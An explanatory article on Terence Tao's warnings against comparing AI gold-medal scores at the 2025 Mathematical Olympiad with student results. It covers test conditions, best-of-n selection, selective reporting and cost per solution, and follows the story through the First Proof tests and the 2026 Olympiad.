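# Terence Tao's cautions about comparing AI results at the Mathematical Olympiad with human performance

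## The 2025 Olympiad results and what Tao posted

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had earned a gold-medal score on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. That month, Terence Tao argued in posts on Mastodon that such a score means little without knowing the test conditions, including the time, tools and help allowed, the number of attempts, and how the submitted attempt was chosen. He also declined to comment on self-reported results from competitors that had not disclosed their methods beforehand.

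Tao is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006 (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). He became the Olympiad's youngest ever gold medallist in 1988 and was due to attend the 2025 event as Patron of the IMO and guest lecturer (Australian Maths Trust, 2025).

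### The contest

Each country sends up to six students and a team leader, who is often a professional mathematician. On each of two days, the students have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. They may ask the invigilators what a phrase in a problem means, but they may not talk to one another or to the leader. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each answer is a written proof worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Afterwards the leaders argue for their students' marks, and graders called coordinators apply the same mark scheme to every script.

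About half of the contestants win a medal, and roughly one in twelve wins gold. The share of golds varies from year to year because scores are whole numbers and the IMO has no tie-break, so contestants with the same score must get the same medal. In 2025 the threshold for gold was 35 points, and the IMO's *Results* list 72 golds among 630 contestants from 110 countries, or 11.4 per cent. A figure of 67 golds, which circulated on the closing day and still turns up, is too low. Forty-six of the 72 had exactly 35 points, so if the threshold had been one point higher, only 26 students, about 4 per cent, would have won gold.

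The pile-up occurred because five problems were manageable for a strong contestant and the sixth was not. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, who rated five of the 2025 problems easy to medium and the sixth "brutal". Only one other year since 2000 had as many problems in the easy-to-medium range, and only two other problems in that time were rated brutal. Six contestants got full marks on problem 6, another 55 got partial marks, and the other 569 got none. Five students had perfect papers, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores*.

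In nearly every case, a score of 35 points in 2025 meant five complete solutions and no points on the remaining problem. It is also the score one would expect from any competent, reliable solver of medium problems, which makes it somewhat less strange that two rival companies reported the same number.

### Two announcements and two sets of graders

OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July, in a post on X by Alexander Wei, a research scientist there. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), published the same day by the software developer Simon Willison, reproduces the main part of the post. Wei described an unnamed experimental model that was tested in two sessions of four and a half hours each, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved problems 1 to 5 and produced no solution to problem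 6, for 35 points. Three former IMO medallists chosen by OpenAI marked each proof independently, and the company counted a score as final once all three agreed. It also put the proofs online.

Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July with *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), which reported the same total for a version of the company's Gemini model. The model had solved the same five problems, also in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators graded Gemini's solutions, using the criteria they had applied to the students' work. In 2024, two of the company's more specialised systems had together scored 28, one point short of that year's gold threshold.

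Who does the marking matters because the IMO does not publish its mark schemes. About two weeks before the contest, Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator, discussed this on the forum for users of Lean, software that checks proofs written in a formal language. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a thread that Jiang had opened that year, Myers wrote that a proper comparison with human scores needs the same mark scheme and the same coordinators, and that AI developers should already have been asking the organisers for both. After OpenAI's announcement, he added that he did not think any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed its scripts. Forum members also disagreed about the proofs, which OpenAI's model had written in a clipped style. One member liked the style, while another could not follow the proofs and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. None of this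 shows that the score of 35 was wrong, and anyone could have found an error in the public proofs, but a panel that the competitor picks is a weaker check than the contest's own.

The IMO's own check was also limited. Its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and praised the solutions as clear and precise. But in the IMO's closing-day statement, which a member of the Lean forum copied into Jiang's thread, he had said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, possible human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Luong and Lockhart's announcement likewise notes that the IMO reviewed the submitted answers but not the system or process behind them. *IMO 2025* (2025), an attendee's account of the event, goes further and calls any talk of "officially graded" solutions a misrepresentation at best, since consulting a few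 individual coordinators is different from grading through channels that all the responsible officials endorse. That seems too hard on DeepMind, given that the president confirmed the score, but it is fair as a warning that the score covers only the correctness of the proofs, because coordinators cannot tell from a written proof how it was produced.

The timing of the announcements also caused a dispute. Myers reported from the closing party, after talking to the IMO's secretary general, that the jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for developers to announce results so close to the contest, and that the coordinators wanted them to wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), said that a board member had asked the company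 only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had posted at about 6 p.m. local time. According to VOV's *Strong medal finish puts Vietnam 9th at International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the ceremony started two hours earlier.

### What Tao posted, and when

In a short first post on the subject, Tao observed that there had been no official controlled competition for AI models at that year's IMO, and hoped there would be a controlled environment for scientific comparisons by the next year. In a controlled test, someone other than the competitors sets the rules in advance. Tao published the post at about 3:30 a.m. Universal Time on 19 July, more than four hours before OpenAI's announcement. The time comes from the post's identifying number, in which Mastodon encodes the moment of publication.

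The thread that became famous followed later on 19 July, in three parts. Tao began by saying that the capability of AI tools varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance they get and with how their users report the results, although people are tempted to treat a task as either within the ability of current tools or beyond it. He then used the Olympiad as a metaphor. He described the format for human contestants and how much a medal means under it, then listed ways a team leader might change the conditions in the students' favour, from allowing extra days to quietly withdrawing after a failure. In every variant the students still write the solutions. He suggested that a team that might not reliably reach bronze under standard test conditions could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones.

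Tao concluded that one should be wary of simple like-for-like comparisons between AI models, or between AI models and the human contestants, without a controlled test whose method the competing teams did not choose themselves.

Within hours, Tao edited the last part to add the sentence that people quoted most, saying that he would not be commenting on "any self-reported AI competition performance results" whose methodology had not been disclosed before the competition. By the morning of 20 July, a member of the Lean forum had pasted it without comment into Asher's 2025 thread, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*. In a further edit, Tao noted that his remarks were "not specific to any single result of this nature".

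In a later thread, which readers of the technology forum Hacker News were discussing from 25 July, Tao wrote about the cost of each attempt and the share of attempts that succeed. The thread continues the same argument, but it is less about the Olympiad than about how to report AI results in general.

### Whether he was answering OpenAI

Many readers had no doubt that Tao was referring to OpenAI. He posted the thread within a day of the company's announcement, used the Olympiad as his example, and mentioned that gold had required 35 out of 42, the score OpenAI had just reported. His added refusal to comment closely fit the case of OpenAI, which had reported its own result, chosen the people who marked it, and given no account of its method beforehand. When DeepMind announced its silver-level score in 2024, Tao had called it "great work" and offered preliminary impressions, although he had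 been travelling and had not fully digested it. Readers who remembered that could take his silence in 2025 as pointed.

Tao's thread can also be read less favorably, as an attempt to change the standard after a bad forecast. Asher, a researcher who works on AI tools for Lean, reminded the forum that Tao had said current models and methods were not sufficient for such a result. Asher counted himself among the many who had been wrong.

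Tao had put his central complaint, the lack of a controlled competition, in writing before OpenAI announced anything. In an interview the month before, he had described a possible AI olympiad in which models would receive the same problems as the students, the same time and the same judges. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had voiced a similar worry in Jiang's thread in June. He said he was nervous about the coming weeks because nobody knew which companies would take part and which would keep quiet if they did badly. OpenAI's announcement very probably prompted Tao's longer thread, or at least affected its timing, but he had already made the argument.

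Tao's argument was narrower than either camp made it. He showed that extra time, outside help and discarding failed attempts can change a score enormously. That does not establish that they changed the score of OpenAI's model, and Tao did not say they had. Nor did he say that a model could not reach gold under the students' conditions. Shreyas Srinivas, arguing against OpenAI's claim in Asher's thread, credited Tao with the view that the comparison with human competitors is "utterly meaningless". Tao's position was much weaker: he was wary of simplistic comparisons when a controlled test is missing, which leaves room for careful comparisons and better tests. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* was closer, reporting him as saying that what AI can do depends on the testing methodology.

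Even after the second edit, Tao's remark applies to OpenAI's result, because the remark covers every result that fits its description and OpenAI's does. DeepMind's result, which nobody outside the company and the IMO had seen when Tao wrote, fits in part. The coordinators had marked its proofs, so the score did not depend on the company's word, but the account of the conditions did.

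## How time, tools, teamwork and selection change a score

Tao argues from the premises that an AI tool's capability is a range and that changing the test conditions can take the same students from below bronze to reliable gold. If both are true, nobody can directly compare a student's score with an AI score obtained under unknown or different conditions. Because the first premise is about AI and the second is about people, the argument also requires that whatever a team leader could do for the students has a counterpart in what a developer can do for a model.

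### The seven altered formats

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces Tao's full list of altered formats, which starts with time. The team leader gives the students several days for each question instead of four and a half hours for three. In a science-fiction version, only four and a half hours pass in the exam hall, but the students spend months or years inside an expensive "time acceleration machine". The AI counterpart is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a problem rather than during training. A developer can let a model run for days. A time limit also constrains a model much less than a student, because a developer can use enough chips to fit days of work into the contest's hours.

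The leader might also rewrite the questions beforehand in a form that the students find easier. Similarly, people could translate each problem into a formal language for an AI system. Or the leader might let the students use calculators, computer algebra packages, textbooks, internet search and proof assistants such as Lean. Developers can connect a model to all of these.

Two more changes give the students help during the exam. In the first, all six work on the same problem together and share partial progress and dead ends, much as several copies of a model can run in parallel and exchange results. In the second, the team leader may suggest promising approaches and step in when a student spends too long on a hopeless one. A developer can do the same by naming a method in the prompt, or by watching the run and restarting it. A scaffold is a program that prompts a model, has its answers checked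 and makes it try again. It can do part of the leader's job without a person, although unlike the leader it does not know the solution.

The last two changes on the list involve selection. In the first, all six students give their solutions to the team leader, who submits only the best one for each question. AI researchers call this best-of-n, where a system makes n separate attempts at a problem and submits only the one judged best. In the second, if no student has a satisfactory solution, the leader submits nothing and the team withdraws unnoticed. A company does the same when it tests a model privately and publishes only a good result. This changes which scores the public sees, but not the scores themselves.

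### A worked example

Best-of-n is the easiest of these changes to quantify. Suppose a student solves each of the six problems with probability 0.4 and never gets partial credit. The expected score is 6 × 0.4 × 7 = 16.8 points, just under the 19 needed for bronze in 2025. Bronze requires three full solutions, and the student has a 46 per cent chance of reaching it. Gold requires five, and the chance of solving five or more is 6 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6 + 0.4⁶, or about 4 per cent.

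If six such students attempt every problem separately, and their leader always picks a correct solution when there is one, the team fails on a problem only if all six students fail. Its chance of solving each problem is therefore 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95 per cent. The chance of solving five or more problems rises to 97 per cent, although no student has become better at mathematics.

The calculation makes three generous assumptions:

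- **Independence.** If all six students think alike and fail on the same problems, the extra attempts add nothing and the chance of gold stays at 4 per cent.
- **Reliable selection.** If the leader overlooks a correct solution one time in five, the chance per problem drops to 76 per cent and the chance of gold to 56 per cent.
- **Equal difficulty.** A student who solves three of the problems with probability 0.8 and has no chance on the other three also expects 16.8 points. However many attempts that student makes, the score can never exceed 21.

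So the arithmetic supports Tao's claim that selection can produce a reliable gold from students who often miss bronze, but it does not show that this usually happens. How much selection improves a real system's score depends on how varied its attempts are and how well it can recognise a correct proof.

### AlphaProof in 2024

DeepMind's silver-level result of 2024 used several of the altered formats, which the company disclosed. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. A specialised system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation, but the systems took up to three days over the others.

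The other three solutions came from AlphaProof, a system that searches for proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the team had a public Gemini model with access to Python generate hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. For each remaining problem, it generated many variants of the statement, such as simpler or more general cases, and trained itself on those until it could prove the original. Each problem it solved took two to three days. Under the students' time limit and on the same hardware, only the geometry solution would have counted, for a score of 7 points instead of 28.

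The paper also measured how extra computation affected AlphaProof's results. On past IMO problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33 per cent with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips per problem, 44 per cent with 12 chip-hours, 54 per cent with 50 chip-days and 58 per cent with 500 chip-days. This supports Tao's premise that capability is a range, but the share of problems solved less than doubled when computation increased 360,000-fold. Tao's "several orders of magnitude" therefore fits the variation in resources here better than the variation in scores.

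Tao had already raised both conditions in 2024, when he praised DeepMind's result but noted the heavy computation per problem and the human help with translation. In the same post he declined to compare DeepMind's systems directly with NuminaMath, a model that had recently won a prize for solving easier problems with numerical answers, because NuminaMath was fully automated and used far fewer resources.

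### One model, two very different scores

A better test of the second premise would hold the model fixed and change only the conditions. Two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available in July 2025, come close to doing this.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested Gemini on the 2025 problems soon after their release. For each problem, the model wrote 32 proofs and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one remained. Human graders marked only the winner. The researchers ran the whole procedure four times and averaged the results, so graders marked 24 of the 768 proofs Gemini wrote. Gemini scored 13.3 points out of 42, well short of a bronze medal.

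Even that score owed a lot to selection. One of the graders looked through some of the raw proofs and informally estimated that, without the tournament, the models would probably have scored below 10 per cent, or about 4 points. Gemini still fell far short of the formula, by which 32 independent attempts with perfect selection would turn a 5 per cent chance per attempt into 81 per cent. It got less than a third of the marks. Its chances were far from equal across the problems, as it averaged 5 points out of 7 on problem 3 and none on problems 2 and 6, and the tournament may well have discarded some good proofs.

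Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported that the same model solved five of the six problems when they placed it in a scaffold. The scaffold works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that stress rigour over finding an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft. Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens, or pieces of text, on one round of thinking, and it nearly always used them up on the first draft, so this step also gives it more time.
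3. The model, now with a grader's instructions, goes through the proof line by line and lists errors and gaps.
4. It can check the list for false alarms, then revises the proof and returns to the grading step.
5. The scaffold accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious errors keep appearing.

Huang and Yang switched off web search, code and all other tools. At first they gave the model hints, telling it to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Later they removed the hints and still obtained solutions to both, but with more computation. This suggests that hints and time, two entries on Tao's list, can partly substitute for each other.

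The jump from 13 points to five solutions does not cleanly measure the scaffold's effect. MathArena reported an average over four runs, while Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" for each problem and do not give the number. Their paper therefore shows that the scaffold can produce five solutions, but not how often it does. The two results were also marked differently. Epoch AI pointed out in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified the scaffold's result, although it thought the result fitted the other evidence.

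Results from another contest provide firmer support. After Huang and Yang had published their code, an outside team, MathArena, ran it on newer problems from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5 per cent with the scaffold, enough for third place among 434 human participants, and 57.7 per cent without it, enough for 92nd. A gap that large is hard to explain without accepting Tao's premise that the conditions can decide the result.

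### What the companies said about their own runs

The table below shows how much of Tao's list applied to the two gold-level results of 2025. The information on OpenAI comes from posts by its staff, which Mowshowitz collects, and from a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The information on DeepMind comes mainly from the announcement by Luong and Lockhart. The table has no row for silent withdrawal because that concerns what a company publishes.

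| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, with hours of thinking | Within the 4.5-hour limit, with added thinking time |
| Wording of the problems | Official statements | Official statements |
| Tools and reference works | No tools, no internet | Natural language throughout; access to a corpus of good solutions |
| Teamwork | Parallel computation with a "multi-agent component" | "Parallel thinking" that explores and combines several solutions |
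| Hints | Not stated | General hints on approaching IMO problems |
| Choice of the final proof | Not stated | Combines possible solutions before answering; details not stated |

If these accounts are accurate, much of the list does not apply. Nobody translated the problems by hand, as people did in 2024, and neither model had days to work on them. OpenAI explicitly excluded tools. Critics of Tao's thread could reasonably say that it focused on kinds of help the companies had not used.

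The remaining kinds of help are harder to dismiss because computers can supply them in bulk. OpenAI and DeepMind both kept to the contest's hours, but neither said how much computation it used in that time, which is the situation Tao's time acceleration machine describes. Both also ran several lines of work in parallel. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Noam Brown confirmed this for OpenAI and said that the team probably could not go into much detail about the techniques. DeepMind's corpus of solutions resembles the past papers that every contestant studies if the model learned from it beforehand, or a textbook in the exam room if the model could consult it during the test. DeepMind's hints were general, so they were weaker than the leader's hints in Tao's list, but students do not get even general hints during the exam.

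### Whether parallel attempts are unfair

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Tao's points were valid but mattered little. He argued that if OpenAI ran many copies of its model at once, AI systems can also do that in the real world, and counting it is as fair as letting a human use many neurons at once. In his view, anyone who wants a result with limited computation can ask for a separate category.

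He is right about what the system can do. Someone who wants a problem solved cares little whether one copy of a model or a thousand worked on it, provided that the system itself recognises the good answer. When the model picks its own best proof, as in MathArena's tournament, the selection is part of its ability, whereas a person who picks the proof adds their own ability. But people also use a medal to compare the system with a contestant, and the objection fails there because IMO contestants work alone. If six contestants pooled their work, it would be misleading to report their joint score as if one student had earned it. So the same 35 points can be good evidence that a system solves such problems but weak evidence that it is as good as a gold medallist.

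Mowshowitz also wrote that 99.99 per cent of high school students would still almost always score zero if they had all the advantages Tao described except proof assistants, internet search and very explicit hints. The formula is consistent with this. For a student with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each problem, six attempts raise the chance to 0.6 per cent, and a team of six such students would still solve nothing 96 per cent of the time, leaving no correct proof to select.

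This limits Tao's argument without refuting it. His example concerned national teams, whose members can already solve some of the problems, and extra attempts change scores most in that middle range. It does rule out the dismissive view that enough computation would have won gold for any model. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Sequoia Capital, for example, that the team "threw a lot of compute" at Problem 6 and that the model ended with "no answer". Huang and Yang later tried their scaffold with two other leading models as well as Gemini, and all three failed on the same problem.

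But a machine can make far more than six attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, about 700 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one correct proof. The hard part is then finding the correct proof among hundreds of wrong ones. A proof assistant does that almost perfectly for formal proofs, which is one reason AlphaProof could make use of days of searching. For proofs in ordinary language, the model has to check its own work accurately, and the gap between MathArena's result and the scaffold's suggests that better checking can raise scores a great deal.

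### The difficulty of the year's problems

Tao's list covers conditions that a team leader or AI developer can change. It leaves out the difficulty of that year's problems, which neither controls. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, four full solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, while gold required five in the other seven. DeepMind's four solutions in 2024 would have won gold in any of those three years.

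Differences in problem difficulty also make the 2024 and 2025 results hard to compare, even apart from the time limit. Epoch AI notes that, on Evan Chen's difficulty scale, the five problems that the companies' models solved in 2025 were rated from 5 to 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it didn't test whether the newer models could solve a problem of about that difficulty. Epoch AI concluded that their real achievement was reliability, since each model had a single submission per problem and made no logical error in five proofs.

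The ratings also describe difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest of the six for humans, yet in Balunovic and colleagues' evaluation Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1 point on it and 5 on problem 3, which Chen rated much harder. Epoch AI suspects that language models lack the spatial intuition that makes problem 1 easy. A person sees at a glance that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, but the companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. A different set of six problems, equally hard for the students, could therefore have given the models a noticeably higher or lower score under the same rules.

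## Disclosing the method, the failures and the cost

A score does not show the conditions behind it, so Tao wanted someone other than the competitors to set the rules. He also wanted competitors to disclose their methods before the contest and to report failures along with successes. A company that writes its own rules can pick ones that suit its model. If it describes its method only after seeing the score, it can describe the run that worked. If it leaves out its failures, readers can't work out what share of all its attempts solved the problem.

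### An olympiad for AI models

In June 2025, Tao suggested to the podcaster Lex Fridman an AI olympiad with the same problems, time limit and judges as the students' contest. He said the models would have to write in ordinary language rather than a formal one, because the contest's judges would grade the answers.

OpenAI's run in July came close to the event Tao had described in June, except for the judges. Some readers accused him of changing his standard once a model had met it. They have a point, because his July list of conditions was longer than the June one. But the June event would have required companies to enter before they knew how well their models would do, whereas OpenAI announced its run after it had the score.

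That difference matters a great deal when several teams are trying. Suppose ten teams test their models privately, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of gold, and only those that win gold announce their results. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the public has about an 89 per cent chance of hearing of at least one gold. On average, two teams win gold and the other eight don't report their failures.

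If each team's chance were 80 per cent, at least one gold would be practically certain, so the news would look similar. The report that some team won gold is therefore only 1.12 times as likely with strong models as with weak ones. If a single team had announced its entry beforehand, its gold would be four times as likely with a strong model as with a weak one. A public list of entrants restores much of the lost information, because readers can then see which teams entered but reported no result. The same arithmetic applies when one company tries ten versions of a model and announces the best.

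Mathematicians also report selectively. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, Tao says that they leave out their trial and error because it is embarrassing, and that "we only like to publish our wins". He was complaining there that AI models have no record of failed ideas to learn from.

### How far the 2025 results fell short

Nobody kept a public list of entrants in 2025, so it was impossible to tell afterwards whether companies had kept quiet about bad results, as Buzzard had worried they would. Some developers published results short of gold. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in Scientific American that ByteDance had reported a silver-level performance with four problems solved. The start-up Harmonic had posted formal proofs for five. MathArena published the clear failures. It tested companies' public models, so it didn't need their consent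 to publish the results.

Dolinar had said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods. *IMO 2025*, whose writer helped to set and grade the problems, calls for an arbiter outside the companies to choose the test's parameters and publish them. It also reports that at a dinner straight after the closing ceremony, employees of an unnamed AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. A grader can give a sound opinion on a proof over dinner, but the writer understandably objected to the phrase "officially graded".

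*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by another grader, points out that a few extra words or examples in the prompt can make these problems much easier. The writer would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere. The proofs that OpenAI and DeepMind published do not reveal the prompts.

The published proofs are still strong evidence that both models could solve five of the problems. The problems were new, anyone could read the proofs, and competent people had marked them. Selective reporting cannot make a wrong proof correct. The companies' later descriptions of the conditions are also some evidence, since many employees would know if they were false. All of this is worth considering even though it arrived after the contest.

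Tao's demand for advance disclosure makes more sense as a way to learn how reliably a model succeeds. A company that states beforehand how many attempts it will make, and who or what will choose among them, cannot change either after seeing the answers. It can disclose this without revealing how it trained the model. But the statement is only a promise, and Dolinar's difficulty remains unless an outsider runs the test or can inspect the records.

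### What a solution costs

According to Data Party THU's summary in *AI’s Shift from Gold Medals to Cost‑Effective Quantitative Success*, Tao said in his later July thread that AI was moving from a stage where people asked which system did something first to one where they needed to know a system's cost, reliability and demands on human experts.

Tao gave the example of a tool that uses $1,000 of computation per attempt at an olympiad-level problem and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, a solution takes five attempts and costs $5,000 on average. Reporting only the successful attempts, he wrote, "would give a highly misleading impression of the actual cost".

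The actual cost can differ widely from the average. A user who budgets exactly $5,000 has a 33 per cent chance of getting nothing, because the probability that all five attempts fail is 0.8⁵. To be 95 per cent sure of a solution, the user needs money for 14 attempts. Someone also has to check whether each attempt worked. If each check costs $200, the average rises to $6,000, because the user pays to check the failures too.

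Tao noted that the cost could be higher still if failures are correlated. Suppose the tool solves one problem in five at the first attempt and can never solve the other four. A user who stops after five failed attempts at a problem spends $1,000 on the first and $5,000 on each of the others, or $21,000 for one solution. The success rate on first attempts is 20 per cent whether or not failures are correlated, so even an honestly reported rate does not determine the cost of a solution unless the user also knows how failures are correlated.

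The reported cost should also include experts' time. Data Party THU's summary counts the cost of well-paid specialists who stand by to rescue the system, even if they never have to step in. A company could truthfully say such a run involved no human intervention, but a customer without those specialists could not safely repeat it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tao had said that tools that work 20 or 80 per cent of the time are not good enough for many uses, and are in some ways worse than useless.

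Expensive tools can still be worth the money. Tao's Equational Theories Project worked out which of about 4,700 simple algebraic laws imply which others, a total of some 22 million questions. According to Data Party THU, cheap brute-force methods settled about 90 per cent of them, and medium-strength theorem-proving programs another 9 per cent. Human experts helped with 0.9 per cent, and the last 0.1 per cent needed people working with costly AI systems, though language models played little part in the project.

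At Tao's price of $1,000 an attempt, running an expensive tool once on every question would cost $22 billion. Using it only for the last 0.1 per cent would cost $22 million. A powerful tool used only on the questions left over may fail more often than a cheap one used on the easy cases, so comparing their success rates without knowing which problems each was given would be as misleading as comparing medals.

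### First Proof

In 2026 a group of mathematicians built First Proof, a test with most of the features Tao wanted, though for research problems rather than olympiad ones. In February they posted ten problems from their own research whose proofs they had not published. Anyone could work on them for a week with any AI system, and then the organisers released their own solutions.

The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the language models together solved at least six of the ten problems. But the organisers did not formally grade the solutions, found some nearly impossible to check, and could not always tell how much mathematicians had guided the models.

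OpenAI admitted that its entry had this difficulty. Its *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts, and that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". Staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this human input "strictly against the rules of the project", although the organisers had not enforced any rules. Tao's list from the year before includes both giving hints and having a person pick the best answer. OpenAI disclosed its method afterwards, but this still helped readers judge how far to discount the result.

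Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves in the second round, which they describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They announced the round in March and required each entry to be a program that used publicly available models. The program had to take in all ten problems at once and return its answers within 24 hours with no further human input. It could use any amount of computation but had to log how much it used, and the organisers could publish its code, logs and output. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the solutions, which were labelled with random animal names to hide whose they were. At least two referees read each solution, and it passed if it needed no more than minor revisions.

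Only four teams entered under these rules. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that OpenAI was the only big company among them. The others were academic groups that had built scaffolds around commercial models.

ETH Zurich, working with Aarhus University, came first, solving six problems. Its system passed ChatGPT's answers to a "council" of models that also included Claude and Gemini. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, came second with a scaffold around ChatGPT, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and a Princeton system that relied mainly on Gemini. Because some proofs were on the border between minor and major revisions, Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives ranges of six or seven problems for ETH and four or five for OpenAI.

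For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a passing solution. No user of a single system should expect that combined total, but Abouzaid and colleagues also published the separate verdicts for each system, along with the costs. Abouzaid told Howlett that some wrong answers cost nearly $1,000, the price per attempt that Tao had made up for his example.

The comparison with humans is much weaker than Castelvecchi's headline suggests. No mathematician sat the test. The organisers chose problems that their contributors had already solved, so the human score of ten out of ten was settled before the test began. The contributors had also taken longer. They spent several days on the first problem, four to five weeks on the fifth and four to five months on the sixth, while each AI system had a day for all ten.

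The problem selection also put AI at a disadvantage. The organisers tested several models on candidate problems for up to half an hour, dropped two that AI had found a way to solve using existing papers, and kept ten that none of those models had solved. A score of six on these problems probably understates how well a system would do on ordinary problems of the same length.

The strict rules excluded the strongest systems. Castelvecchi notes that Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were ineligible because the public could not use either. In February, according to Howlett, the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models. The best-controlled results therefore described systems some way behind the companies' best, and people still depended on what companies chose to announce about those. First Proof planned a third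 round for August to October 2026 with a similar process.

### The 2026 Olympiad

Tao had hoped in July 2025 for a controlled environment by the following year's IMO, and the 2026 contest in Shanghai partly provided one. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that technology firms received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers within a set time. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks, which seven of the 666 students also achieved. Xiaohongshu said that the test prohibited human intervention and that the company had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

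If that description is right, the companies no longer set the time limit or chose the markers, a clear improvement on OpenAI's arrangements in 2025. But the description comes from a competitor, and AFP doesn't list the entrants or give the number of attempts or the amount of computation used. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the two companies with full marks were the only entrants or two of twenty. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu also said it would release its model, dots-note-3.0, for anyone to use, which would at least let outsiders repeat the test.

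The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a different contest, reserved awards for publicly accessible models whose results the jury could reproduce (IOAI, 2026). Its *AI Model Track* scheduled two six-hour sessions for AI systems in August 2026, alongside the human contest, and allowed people only to start the run. IOAI accepted results only from representatives who had registered beforehand. It also ranked the AI systems separately from the students, which avoids the comparison that Tao distrusted.

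By then, full marks at the IMO no longer distinguished the leading models. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models from different companies and reported 42 points for each, according to AFP. The models could still be compared on cost and reliability, but selective reporting persisted there. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* explains that the testers ran each model several times, took its best score on each problem, and listed the price of the single best run. Cline openly says that this price excludes the other attempts. Five attempts at 12 cents each would still total only 60 cents, but that is five times the price in the headline.

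### OpenAI's ten results

Shortly after the Olympiad, OpenAI published solutions to ten research problems, found by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. OpenAI said nobody had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade. According to Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the announcement came with a paper, proofs in Lean, and a document in which the model reconstructed how it had reached each proof. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000, based on an earlier model's prices.

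This was far more than OpenAI had disclosed about its Olympiad run, and the Lean proofs meant that readers did not have to trust a panel of markers. Willison called it a decent level of transparency but said it lacked the prompts and the number of problems on which OpenAI had spent $2,000 without reaching a solution.

How many problems OpenAI tried affects what a mathematician should expect from the model, though not whether the theorems are true. If it tried only these ten, the model succeeded every time and each result cost under $2,000. If it tried a hundred and spent as much on each failure, each result cost up to $20,000. That could still be a good price for solving a problem that had been open for a decade, but a mathematician who brought the model one such problem would have a one-in-ten chance of an answer.

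## How the cautions fit Tao's view of AI in research

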